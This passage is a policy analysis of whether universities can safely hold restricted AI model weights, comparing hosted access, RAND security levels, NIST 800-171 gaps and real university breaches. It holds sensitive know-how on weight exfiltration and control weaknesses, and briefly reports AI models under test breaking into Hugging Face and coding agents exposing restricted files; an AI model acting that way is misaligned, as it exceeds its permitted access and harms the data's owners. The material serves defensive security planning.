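Toh and Jain argue mainly against public release. Some of their points, such as the endless re-uploading of modified versions, apply less to a lab that has signed a contract, but the loss of control applies to any copy, however reputable its holder.

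Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI in 2026, wants only responsible researchers to have access to the most powerful biological models, and wants the models' security features to be hard to remove. This points towards hosting the models. Most of the article is about training data, but NTI also plans to work with partners on a platform that demonstrates managed access to models.

A commercial version of the idea already exists. According to Times Higher Education's *Moats are still shallow, stakes are much higher*, Anthropic offers the public a frontier model with filters that block dual-use work in biology and hacking, and gives vetted partners a less restricted version.

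Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe a more controlled arrangement, the trusted research environment. Approved researchers send their code to the data. The code runs on isolated machines that accept no incoming internet connections, and the operator controls which software packages anyone can install. Someone checks for risk before the results leave the environment. Health researchers in Britain and the United States already work this way, through services such as OpenSAFELY and the N3C covid-19 enclave.

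The proposal is mostly about pathogen data, but it also bars researchers from exporting the raw weights of models they train inside the environment on highly hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the existing examples don't involve large AI training runs. They want governments to pay for standardised environments.

A university could run one of these itself, and it would then look much like an enclave. The main difference is who guards the weights. In a lab's own enclave, the people who enforce the rules work for the same university as the researchers who may find those rules inconvenient. An outside host doesn't have that conflict of interest, but a host that developed the model has a different one, because it may not welcome unfavorable findings about its product.

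Hosting can also limit the experiments that researchers are able to run. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report on a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, that drew on 39 experts. They were concerned with outside evaluators of closed models, including independent researchers, and they use three levels of access:

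| Access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each output token (a word or part of one), and fine-tune the model |
| White-box | Also examine the weights, internal activity and training data |

Evaluators with only black-box access can try a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions affect which ones they choose. They may also misjudge what caused an output. A university studying how a safeguard fails inside the model would need at least some grey-box access, and often white-box access.

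Supporters of hosting can answer that a researcher doesn't need to possess a model to examine it closely. Under the SL5 standard, people study a model's internals inside the weight enclave, and a host could in principle let a visitor read or change any weight without releasing the file. But somebody has to pay for that service, and Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected even ordinary platforms for biological models to be expensive to set up and maintain.

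### Scaling the rules to the risk

University computing staff already protect sensitive material, and they think the government makes this harder than it needs to be. They have written about CUI under defence contracts, not weights, but their complaint is still relevant because a developer looking for a ready-made standard would probably choose the 110 requirements those contracts impose.

In August 2026 EDUCAUSE (2026) sent comments to the Defense Department's review of CMMC. It argued that the rules need to be more flexible because academic research differs greatly from traditional defence contractors' work. It also said that documentation and administration divert resources from security to compliance. It gave a detailed list of NIST SP 800-171 requirements that it wants the department to revise or reconsider, and said that in many cases people interpret them so differently that institutions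 trying in good faith to comply can't easily do so.

The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, whose members run research computing at 112 universities and national laboratories, sent its own response. CASC (2026) complained about several requirements in particular:

- **Split tunnelling.** This means connecting to a protected system and to other networks at the same time, and the rules forbid it. A researcher therefore can't reach the enclave, the shared cluster and an outside database in the same session.
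- **Approved products.** Encryption needs FIPS validation, and cloud services need approval under FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud providers. The approved products cost more and often do less, and the university must still document how each cloud service meets the requirements.
- **Supporting systems.** The rules extend to systems that protect CUI but don't contain any, such as the campus login service. Universities can't easily change these to comply, so they build duplicates.
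- **Clusters.** NIST had offices with desktops and laptops in mind. Assessors give universities widely varying advice on how the requirements apply to a large shared computer.

The complaint about duplicate systems is the most persuasive, because it concerns security as well as cost. A university's main login service serves the whole campus, and outsiders regularly audit it and test its defences. A second one, built for a few defence projects, is likely to get the minimum investment and less scrutiny. It also makes it harder for staff to link a person's activity on the protected system to their activity elsewhere. A lab with restricted weights could therefore miss an insider who copies a file in one place and uploads it from another.

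CASC supports multifactor authentication, encryption, limited permissions, prompt correction of software flaws, and dividing duties among staff to reduce the risk from insiders. It wants requirements to increase with the sensitivity of the information. In its words, "risk depends on the nature of the data at stake", and not just on how much of it an institution handles.

Applying this principle to weights could make the rules stricter for some models. AlphaFold 3 would need very little protection, but a model trained on data about dangerous pathogens might need more than the 110 requirements provide, even if it were one small file in one lab. People who want lighter rules for most academic work can therefore agree with RAND about the most dangerous models.

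The ban on split tunnelling is also easier to defend for weights than CASC's complaint suggests, because a laptop connected to both the weights and the open internet gives an attacker a possible way to get the file out. CASC sees no clear security benefit for CUI, but an owner of dangerous weights might reasonably keep the ban and accept slower research.

The usual objection to flexible rules is that institutions will be lenient with themselves. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's private assessors, told the department that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification. This is a fair point for weights, because the owner has no other way to know what happens on the university's machines. To make outside checks cheaper and more consistent, CASC asks federal agencies to accept one another's assessments and the government to share the cost for smaller institutions. Five university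 associations had already proposed that lead assessors should know the sector they are assessing, in comments published by the American Council on Education (ACE, 2024).

Arguments on campus are often about who has to do the work. A question to EDUCAUSE's advice column, *Hotline* (2026), describes a security chief caught between researchers who call federal security requirements overreach and a compliance office that calls them mandatory. Looser requirements would ease that dispute, but someone would still have to decide who configures the machine.

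### Poorer institutions and independent critics

Restrictions don't affect all researchers equally. Carter and Butchello warn that checks of a user's legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to review applications. A reviewer can make allowances for a researcher whose institution has no website, for example, but the institution would still need a secure computer to hold the weights.

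Security requirements are a second barrier for smaller institutions. CASC reports that more researchers at smaller US institutions are working with controlled data, and that these institutions often lack the money for a secure enclave or staff who know how to run one. If a developer sends weights only to universities with certified enclaves, it will mostly send them to large research universities such as Johns Hopkins.

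For these researchers, hosted access may be fairer than a download. Carter and Butchello point out that a published model is little use to someone who lacks the hardware or expertise to run it, while a host can supply both. But their interviewees said that some foreign scientists might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers might not want to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

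Independent critics may need to publish things that the developer would prefer to keep quiet. A host's power to monitor users and cut off their access helps stop misuse, but critics have to trust the host not to abuse that power. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, repeat a warning from earlier researchers that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a growing pattern of AI companies restricting releases on security grounds.

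Some large companies make a similar argument for public weights. In a 2026 letter reported by Times Higher Education, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others warned the US government against "premature restrictions" and said that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe. Nvidia has a financial interest in public weights because it sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models. The letter also wasn't about models that their developers consider too dangerous to publish, so it does little to show that a university should hold the weights of those models.

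Toh and Jain propose taking the decision away from developers. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would set the tiers and the conditions of access. Toh and Jain would also require access for auditors and for people who test models by attacking them. This would help a critic whom a company had refused, but it would do less for one whose work the government disliked.

Fairness to poorer institutions and freedom for critics therefore favor different arrangements. A small university gains most from a good hosted service, while a critic of the developer is safest with a copy of the weights or a host that the developer doesn't control.

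### Where the views part

Someone who accepts most of these arguments would still need to answer five questions of fact and judgement before deciding whether to send the weights.

1. **Which attackers must the keeper stop?** Anyone who expects a foreign intelligence service to come for the weights has to doubt nearly every university, and many companies too. Ordinary controls may be enough against careless students and opportunistic criminals. Even the experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about what different attackers can do.
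2. **How have universities done so far?** The case for trusting them relies on their record with medical, genomic and defence data, so breaches of that data count against it.
3. **Can a university manage shared machines and changing staff?** A lab's students and visitors leave every few years, and strangers run their programs on the same cluster. If a university can't keep a model secret under those conditions, it needs a separate environment or an outside host.
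4. **Do enclaves last?** A grant may pay to build one, but someone has to keep correcting its software and closing old accounts after the grant ends.
5. **Does the research need copies?** If hosted systems let academics fine-tune a model and study its internals, a university has little reason to take on the risk of holding the weights. If they don't, refusing copies means giving up some of the research into how dangerous models fail.

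## How much protection dangerous weights need, and how far the usual agreements go

A developer and a university need to agree which attackers they want to stop before they can decide how much security is enough. Some AI companies' safety policies use a scale from RAND (2024), which matches each level of security to the kind of attacker it should stop. RAND wrote it for companies after interviewing 32 experts: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. The groups did not include university computing staff, and a few of the measures are poorly suited to a campus.

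The team compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at weights. Some exploit everyday failures, such as unpatched software or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others involve bribery, planting a job candidate or an armed break-in. Most have real precedents. The experts scored the feasibility of each attack from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, generally assuming that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against.

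### Five classes of attacker

RAND reprinted the five operational capacity (OC) classes unchanged in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights. The classes describe the resources behind an operation.

| Class | Resources | Examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual criminals looking for easy targets | SL2 |
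| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access that a state has built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

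RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most or all attempts by its class of attacker. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. OC4 operations are fairly common. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 a year.

SL1 amounts to sensible office IT, with multifactor authentication, access logs and software updates within two to four weeks. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, not laptops, users log in with physical security keys, an accredited outside firm tries to break in, and qualified staff are on call at all hours. A university that met all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 would have much of this, but the standard doesn't require the outside break-in test or round-the-clock staff. SL2 also doesn't cover threats from insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level and which a university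 lab can hardly ignore.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

They also disagreed about how many people may have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless an organisation cuts the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark sets separate limits for different kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights while taking out very little data, up to 50 may work on them directly in an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

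A lab of a dozen people, plus a few administrators, would fit under any of these limits, so a university might do better than a company on this measure. But the risk to the weights depends on the total number of people with access across every organisation that holds a copy. If a developer with 40 authorised staff sends copies to ten universities, and each authorises 15 people, 190 people have access.

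### What a fully compliant university would still lack

SL3 is the first level that covers threats from insiders as well as organised criminals, so it is the natural target for a lab with a dangerous model. NIST SP 800-171 is one item in RAND's long SL3 benchmark, which also includes the stricter measures of CMMC Level 3. The Defense Department was still defining those measures in 2024.

The table compares the main remaining SL3 measures with the 110 requirements of Revision 2. RAND matched its measures to a different NIST framework, so the marks are judgements, and an assessor might change a few.

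| SL3 measure | Would a fully compliant university have it? | What the 110 requirements provide |
|---|---|---|
| Security training for all staff | Yes | Training in security duties and in the signs of an insider threat |
| Inventory of installed software | Yes | An inventory, and control over which programs run |
| Weights in a few central places, with no extra copies | Partly | Control over who can reach the file, though an approved user may copy it within the system |
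| Machines that do no less sensitive work | Partly | A boundary around the system, which several projects may share |
| Limits of 100, 50 and 20 people | Partly | Access only for those who need it, with no maximum |
| Approval by several people for copies and for changes to sensitive code | Partly | Separation of duties and approval of system changes, where one approver may be enough |
| Automatic detection of unusual traffic, plus checks by hand | Partly | Monitoring for attacks and unauthorised use |
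| Critical updates within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems | Partly | Prompt updates, to a deadline that the university sets |
| Two locked or staffed barriers, with regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Partly | Controlled entry and escorts for visitors |
| Insider programme, with new screening every six months for people who can reach the weights | Partly | Screening before access, and training |
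| Interfaces that resist copying | No | Nothing comparable |
| Constant break-in tests and an expert outside red team | No | Regular assessment of controls, with no simulated attack |
| Decoy files that raise an alarm when someone opens them | No | Nothing comparable |
| Suppliers as secure as the organisation itself | No | Nothing comparable in Revision 2; Revision 3 adds supply chain requirements |
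| Security team of at least 24 people, or 5 per cent of staff if that is more | No | Named responsibilities, with no minimum size |
| Two independent security layers | No | Many controls, with no test that each would hold alone |

Many of the partial matches would be easy to complete. A contract can set the maximum number of users, require a second signature before anyone copies the weights, and give a deadline for updates. Two of the gaps also matter less than they seem. RAND reports that many experts think decoys don't work, and a rule of 5 per cent of headcount makes little sense for a university that employs thousands of lecturers and librarians.

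The lack of a copy-resistant interface is more serious. Rules for sensitive documents concentrate on keeping unauthorised people out, because authorised readers have to be able to read the document. But a researcher usually needs to run or adjust a model, and seldom needs to read the weights themselves. RAND would therefore deny even authorised users direct read access to the weights at SL3, and it suggests three ways to do this.

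One way to let researchers use protected weights is to offer only vetted functions, such as sending in text and getting text back. Fine-tuning can work through two more, one that runs data forward through the model and one that passes corrections back. The security team has to check each function for ways to abuse it. A function that returns a single weight, for instance, could leak the whole model if someone called it billions of times. The second way lets researchers run any code they like on the machine but caps how much data can leave, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour. The third is a computer or network with no outside connection, in a room that no phone or storage device may enter or leave. Inside the room, researchers can do what they want with the weights.

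RAND concedes that many existing ways of working satisfy none of the three, because they give the user full access to the weights. Its examples include popular software for studying a model's internals, which a university safety lab would want to use. Of the three, the isolated room seems the most likely to accommodate such software, but it would be more inconvenient.

The missing red team is a problem because a thief may find weaknesses that an assessor doesn't look for. A CMMC assessor checks that each control exists and works. An SL3 red team is a group of hired attackers who try to steal the weights, with substantial funding, full knowledge of the system and an ordinary employee's login. At a university, skilled outsiders would get a doctoral student's account and try to take the weights. A developer could pay for this test itself, and would probably learn more from it than from the university's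 CMMC score out of 110.

RAND calls for two independent layers, meaning that each should hold even if the other fails completely. A university that encrypts the weights and blocks outgoing network traffic has only one layer if the same administrator can switch off both.

The main finding of *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), is that common security standards, including NIST SP 800-171, weren't designed for AI training. For example, they don't sufficiently cover checkpoints. FAI studied data centres where one company trains frontier models, so its concerns about traffic among thousands of chips hardly apply to a lab with eight, but the checkpoint problem still applies. FAI recommends starting from a proven standard and adding measures for AI, which seems the right form for a university's agreement too.

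### What the top two levels add

At SL4 the organisation keeps the weights only in installations physically separate from everything else. Hardware limits the data leaving them to about 5 per cent of the weights' size a year. One or two people cannot get in without further approval. RAND wants four independent layers of security and a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt with state attackers. It also wants the organisation to vet investors in case they put pressure on it, which for a university would presumably mean vetting donors. RAND doubts that popular machine learning software would pass the security review, because it depends on so many other packages.

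RAND also says that third parties should never have access to the weights at SL4. Taken literally, this would forbid sending a copy to a university, but RAND can't have meant it quite so strictly, since one setting it considered has a separate organisation running the model on its own premises.

For that setting, RAND's solution at SL5 is a sealed device that runs and fine-tunes a model but can't release the weights. A university could keep one on campus, and nobody there could copy the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and it would not help researchers who study a model's internals. The alternative at SL5 is a completely isolated network, with no more than 50 gigabytes of data allowed out each month. Armed guards protect the area, nobody works there alone, and the number of independent security layers rises to eight. RAND judged that no organisation could reach SL5 at the time.

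A group called the SL5 Task Force, which includes security engineers from the leading AI companies, has since tried to work out how one might. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a preliminary draft that covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its weight enclaves would demand a lot of the people who work in them:

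- The enclaves stand in shielded areas with no wireless devices and, unless a safety code requires them, no windows. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.
- The organisation sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. People at the top level go through interviews and new screening every 13 months, and accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.
- Researchers may not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Someone has to test and sign each program first.

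The ban on interactive coding would make research harder for many academics, who tend to study a model by trying something, looking at the result and trying something else. The Task Force isn't sure the vetting is good enough either. It thinks private organisations may need government help to screen people against this class of attacker, and a university would have at least as much trouble as a company.

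The Task Force's main example of a system that needs SL5 is an AI company close to fully automating its own research. Hardly anyone proposes sending that company's model to a university, so this list is not enough reason to rule out universities.

### Small models are easier to steal

RAND assumed that the weights take up terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice or prevent, and that the model has to be online for customers. These assumptions suit frontier language models but may not suit the models a university would receive.

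A model with 40 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 80 gigabytes, or 640 gigabits. A thief could copy it in 64 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a research university's internal network. The table gives the same calculation for other model sizes, and shows how long it would take to copy each file out under RAND's example cap of 400 kilobytes an hour.

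| Model | File size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small biological model, about the size of AlphaFold 3 | 1 GB | Under 1 second | 104 days |
| 40 billion weights, cut to half a byte each | 20 GB | 16 seconds | Nearly 6 years |
| 40 billion weights at two bytes each | 80 GB | 64 seconds | 23 years |
| Frontier model | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 285 years |

Real transfers run slower because disks and software limit their speed, but even a terabyte would be copied out before most on-call staff could respond. Larger weights are easier to protect mainly because an automatic system can flag or block a very large transfer. On a campus where sequencing centres and physicists move large files every day, 80 gigabytes may not look unusual, and one gigabyte certainly won't.

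The second row matters because RAND advises defenders to assume that the thief takes a compressed copy. A model can still work well when each weight is cut to four bits, or half a byte. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

The cap on outgoing data works very well for a frontier model but badly for a small one. RAND suggests limiting the total each year to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size. For a one-gigabyte model that is less than ten megabytes, which a researcher could use up with a few result files. RAND also mentions a looser version that allows each approved researcher to take out one gigabyte a month, but one researcher could then take an entire one-gigabyte model in a month. RAND says the approach may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous. The SL5 standard has the same weakness, and the Task Force says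 organisations will need other controls where the weights aren't much larger than the outputs.

The assumption about customers doesn't fit a university, and the difference helps the university. A research copy doesn't have to serve anyone outside the lab, so it doesn't need an internet connection. A small model may also run on one machine, which can be kept in a locked room for much less than an isolated data centre costs. Although the isolated room is the most expensive of RAND's three interfaces for a company, it may well be the cheapest for a lab with a small biological model. The room would need strict searches, because a fingernail-sized memory card can hold hundreds of copies of a one-gigabyte file.

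### Attackers who use AI

RAND measured attackers in people, months and dollars, and AI has changed what an attacker can do with a given amount of each. The clearest example is the zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND asked for two independent layers at SL3 because attackers might occasionally have a zero-day, and for four at SL4 because state attackers have many. As of late 2026, AI models find serious unknown flaws in widely used software in large numbers. If a criminal group can get zero-days routinely, a system with two layers faces attackers closer to those for whom RAND wanted four. RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially over time.

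There is less direct evidence of how much AI has helped actual thieves. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026, based on security analyses by AI companies, that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. Those companies mostly see misuse of their own products, so they will miss anyone who runs a downloaded model. In July, OpenAI models under test reportedly broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had set out to rob it, and that incident is a better sign of what the models can do.

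Defenders can use the same tools to check their own systems. But a fix protects only the machines that have it, and an attacker can use AI to study the fix and work out how to break into machines that don't have it yet. RAND's seven-day deadline for production systems looks less strict than it did in 2024, and a university that updates its research machines once a term is in a much worse position than it was then.

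AI tools can also cause a leak from inside. RAND noted in its 2026 report that a coding assistant with broad access may show restricted material to users who aren't authorised to see it. The report was about research ideas, but the same could happen with files. A student who runs a coding agent on the machine that holds the weights gives it the same access the student has. An agreement for restricted weights should specify whether people may use such agents on that machine. Most of the usual data agreements were written before this question came up.

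AI helps attackers less with bribing a technician or walking out with a drive than with attacking software, and it is of little use from outside against a machine with no outside connection. Physical isolation and vetting people therefore matter more, relative to software defences, than they did when RAND drew up its lists.

### What AI companies say about their own security

It would be unfair to turn universities away for missing a level that the developers miss too. But the developers' public statements are hard to compare with RAND's scale because they mostly describe targets.

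*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, which sets a security target "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could help someone do serious harm. The paper criticises that wording as vague. By "aligned" the company means that it follows RAND's goals and principles, not the specific measures. The framework recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt this. It argues against going higher in some other cases because that would hold back innovation.

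Anthropic's position has moved in a similar direction. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that some commitments, including one to a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them, since otherwise it would fall behind. Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) several times, and version 3.4 took effect in July.

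The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is keeping its existing protections, known as ASL-3, for all its models and now includes insider threats. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends security that would stop even a chief executive from stealing the weights, and names SL4. thezvi objects that a company should be trying hard to do at least what it wants everyone to do. The objection is reasonable, although Anthropic is at least open about the difference between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

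No leading developer appears to have published an outside assessment showing which RAND level it has reached. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes the companies' security commitments as voluntary and their approaches as inconsistent. Mitch, Malone and colleagues examined seven American schemes for enforcing security, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found less compliance where checks or enforcement were weak. They expect self-regulation to leave AI companies' standards uneven. The same reasoning counts against relying on a university's attestation.

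The leading companies are probably around SL2 or SL3, with some SL4 measures, but this is a guess that they could replace with evidence.

### Matching the level to the weights

RAND deliberately doesn't say which models need which security level. That depends on who would gain from a theft, and the cost of training is a useful guide. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a state that steals such a model saves a great deal of money and time. A small biological model costs far less to train, so a state with its own laboratories and pathogen data could probably build something similar. A terrorist group or a lone extremist with some training in biology could not, so theft might be their only way to get one.

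For the most dangerous biological tools, those at level 4 in Carter and Butchello's scheme, the attackers to plan for are therefore mainly criminals, terrorists and insiders, so the weights need SL3 security. A state might still take the weights if they are easy to get, but a university would be defending against an opportunist, not a billion-dollar operation.

This asks more of a university than SL2, the level one large developer has set itself for misuse, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, the attackers a university has most reason to expect. A developer that accepts SL2 for its own staff can monitor them itself, but once it sends the weights to a campus, it depends on others to monitor the people there.

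A university could reasonably hold Level 3 tools, such as one that designs variants of a single gene-therapy virus, if it meets all 110 requirements and adds the outside break-in test and a few limits on copying. AlphaFold 3 and similar models need no more than SL1. A general-purpose frontier model that its developer considers too dangerous to publish probably needs SL4, which no university is likely to reach soon.

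Full compliance with NIST SP 800-171 therefore gets a university close to SL2 but leaves it well short of SL3. If the model is small enough to run on one machine, the university could close much of the gap by keeping that machine in an isolated room, limiting access to a few users, and testing its security by having outsiders make a serious attempt to steal the weights. The gap is much harder to close for a model that needs a shared cluster, because most of the missing measures assume that the organisation controls everything else that runs on the machine.

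## How well universities have protected what they already hold

A developer deciding whether to trust a university with a dangerous model can look at how well universities have protected medical records, defence research and their staff's personal details. None of the cases below involves model weights, and some resemble a weights leak much more closely than others.

### How often attackers get in

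The British government asks universities and businesses much the same questions about security each year. For the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned a random sample of institutions between August and December 2025. Forty-eight of the 49 higher education institutions (98 per cent) had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 43 per cent of businesses.

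The gap is smaller than it looks, because most British businesses are tiny and large organisations have more for attackers to aim at. Among large firms the figure was 69 per cent, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. "Breach or attack" also includes phishing, messages that try to trick people into giving up a password. An attempt counts even if nobody falls for it, and a university with tens of thousands of mailboxes will get some every day. One university told the interviewers that it doesn't worry about the number because its filters block the messages. The 98 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers steal anything.

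The types of incident are more informative. The percentages below cover only organisations that had noticed at least one breach or attack. The department combined universities with further education colleges because so few colleges took part.

| Type of incident | Colleges and universities (77) | Businesses (1,026) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 96% | 88% |
| Viruses, spyware or other malware, excluding ransomware | 51% | 16% |
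| Staff opening files or networks without authorisation | 29% | 2% |
| Students doing so | 23% | 0% |
| Outsiders doing so | 17% | 2% |
| Ransomware | 14% | 3% |

Colleges and universities reported unauthorised access by staff, and by students, more often than by outsiders. The survey doesn't record what these people opened. Some were probably looking in a colleague's folder, and a business with five employees has few people who could do that. Still, these two figures matter more than the phishing figures to a developer worried about insiders. Both rose from the year before, when they were 22 per cent for staff and 11 per cent for students, although the department warns that the samples are too small to make much of such changes.

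Universities take more precautions than most firms. All 49 universities had a senior person responsible for security, and 45 per cent had acted on every item in the government's ten-step security guidance, compared with 30 per cent of large businesses. But about half held personal data on staff or students that they had neither encrypted nor anonymised. Some are also very short of staff. One IT manager's team had shrunk from five people to one, leaving nobody to keep up with software updates. In Sophos' *Identity-based attacks are responsible for 85% of ransomware in education* (2026), 53 per cent of higher education institutions said they lacked the skills to detect and stop attacks in time, against 35 per cent across all sectors. Sophos has an interest in that finding because it sells security services, but the finding fits what the British interviewers heard.

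Counts of ransomware attacks depend heavily on the gangs' own claims. *Ransomware Attacks Targeting Universities on the Rise* (Danny Palmer, 2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 104 attacks on education worldwide in the first half of 2026, of which the victims had confirmed only 36. Attacks on higher education rose by 8 per cent from the previous six months while attacks on schools fell by a quarter, largely because one active gang, The Gentlemen, prefers universities.

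Education accounts for a small share of all claimed attacks. *Vanderbilt cybersecurity incident impacting campus devices and systems* (Greig, 2026) reports that another firm, Halcyon, counted 2,766 claimed attacks on organisations of all kinds between July and September. Comparing the two firms' counts puts education at roughly 2 per cent of attacks, but this is only a rough guide because the counts cover different months and the firms may count differently.

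### The attack on Vanderbilt

A ransomware gang locks its victim's files and demands money to unlock them. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. On 9 November 2026, Vanderbilt University told students and staff that it was responding to a cybersecurity incident and asked them to shut down university devices and leave the campus Wi-Fi. A new gang called BYOD had added the university to the website where it lists its victims.

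As of mid-November, Vanderbilt had confirmed the disruption but not any theft. It restored the Wi-Fi on Monday night and email, video calls and enrolment services by Tuesday morning. On Wednesday it said full recovery would probably take several weeks. At the end of that week, it was still investigating whether the attackers had taken any data, according to Greig (2026), in *University of Texas at Arlington warns personal information stolen during cyberattack*.

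The gang claims far more. *Ransomware Gang Says It Hacked Vanderbilt University* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the gang as writing, "We have your entire estate and research data." The gang also claimed more than a million Social Security numbers and a "full takeover of your DC". Vanderbilt did not answer Palmer's questions about what kinds of information the attackers had reached. The university has about 14,000 students and more than 6,000 staff, so unless the gang is exaggerating, the Social Security numbers must include those of many former students, applicants and others. The gang has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and its first known victim dates from late September, so there is little history for judging its honesty.

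Independent reports indicate that the attack put research data at risk, but only the gang has said that the data was copied. According to Motycka, in *Ongoing Vanderbilt Hack Focused on Cloud Storage*, the attack reached the university's OneDrive and Box cloud storage and put faculty and student research in jeopardy. CyberScoop's *Vanderbilt University reels following ransomware attack claimed by BYOD group* reports that Vanderbilt asked people to look for files in those services that had moved, changed or gone missing. Research can be in jeopardy because someone has locked or deleted it, so these reports don't establish that anyone copied it, which is the main concern for an owner of restricted weights.

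The claim about the "DC" would matter most for a lab holding model weights. "DC" probably stands for domain controller, a server that checks logins for a whole network. Whoever controls it can usually give themselves access to any machine that relies on it. If the claim is true, the gang could have reached even a well-run secure enclave if it accepted ordinary Vanderbilt logins, but not a computer with its own accounts and no network connection.

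Other universities have confirmed thefts this year, mostly of personal data. The University of Texas at Arlington said hackers took personal information in October but did not say what kind. York University in Canada confirmed the loss of student records going back more than a decade. At Mount Royal University, also in Canada, the attackers demanded $1.9 million, deleted entire drives and claimed to have taken more than ten terabytes of data. If that claim is true, the university failed to stop a transfer at least as large as 125 models of 80 gigabytes each.

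Extortion gangs want files that will embarrass a university into paying. They probably wouldn't recognise model weights if they copied them along with other files. But a gang that isn't paid may publish everything it took, including weights it never set out to steal.

### Theft on behalf of governments

In March 2018, US prosecutors charged nine Iranians connected with a company called the Mabna Institute with breaking into 144 American universities and 176 in other countries, partly on behalf of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to the indictment, the group emailed professors while posing as academics at other universities, praised their articles, and sent them links to fake login pages. It targeted more than 100,000 accounts and got into about 8,000. Prosecutors said the group took more than 31 terabytes of material over roughly four years, much of it journals, theses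 and electronic books that the professors could access through their libraries.

The stolen material was fairly harmless compared with dangerous biological research. But the method was cheap, and it would work against any weights file that a professor can access with only a password. The multifactor authentication that NIST SP 800-171 requires would have blocked much of the theft.

In a later case, American prosecutors allege that a hacker working for the Shanghai branch of China's Ministry of State Security broke into the network of a research university in Texas in February 2020. Three days after he reported the break-in, they say, an intelligence officer told him to target the mailboxes of particular virologists and immunologists working on covid-19, and he later reported that he had the contents. Italian police arrested a suspect in Milan in July 2025, but his lawyer said they had the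 wrong man.

If the allegation is true, a state thought a university's biological research was worth stealing and knew which scientists to target. That is some evidence against relying too much on the argument that a state could build a small biological model itself. It could, but stealing one may be quicker in an urgent situation. The case also took more than five years to become public.

### Data that approved researchers let out

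Someone who leaks weights may already have permission to use them, so the closest parallel is UK Biobank, which has half a million British volunteers. Özcan and colleagues cited it as a precedent for letting researchers download restricted weights, but in 2026 it became a much less convincing example.

UK Biobank began sending data to approved researchers in 2012. The copies were de-identified, meaning they had no names, addresses or health service numbers. The researchers and their institutions signed a contract promising to delete the data at the end of the project and not to share it.

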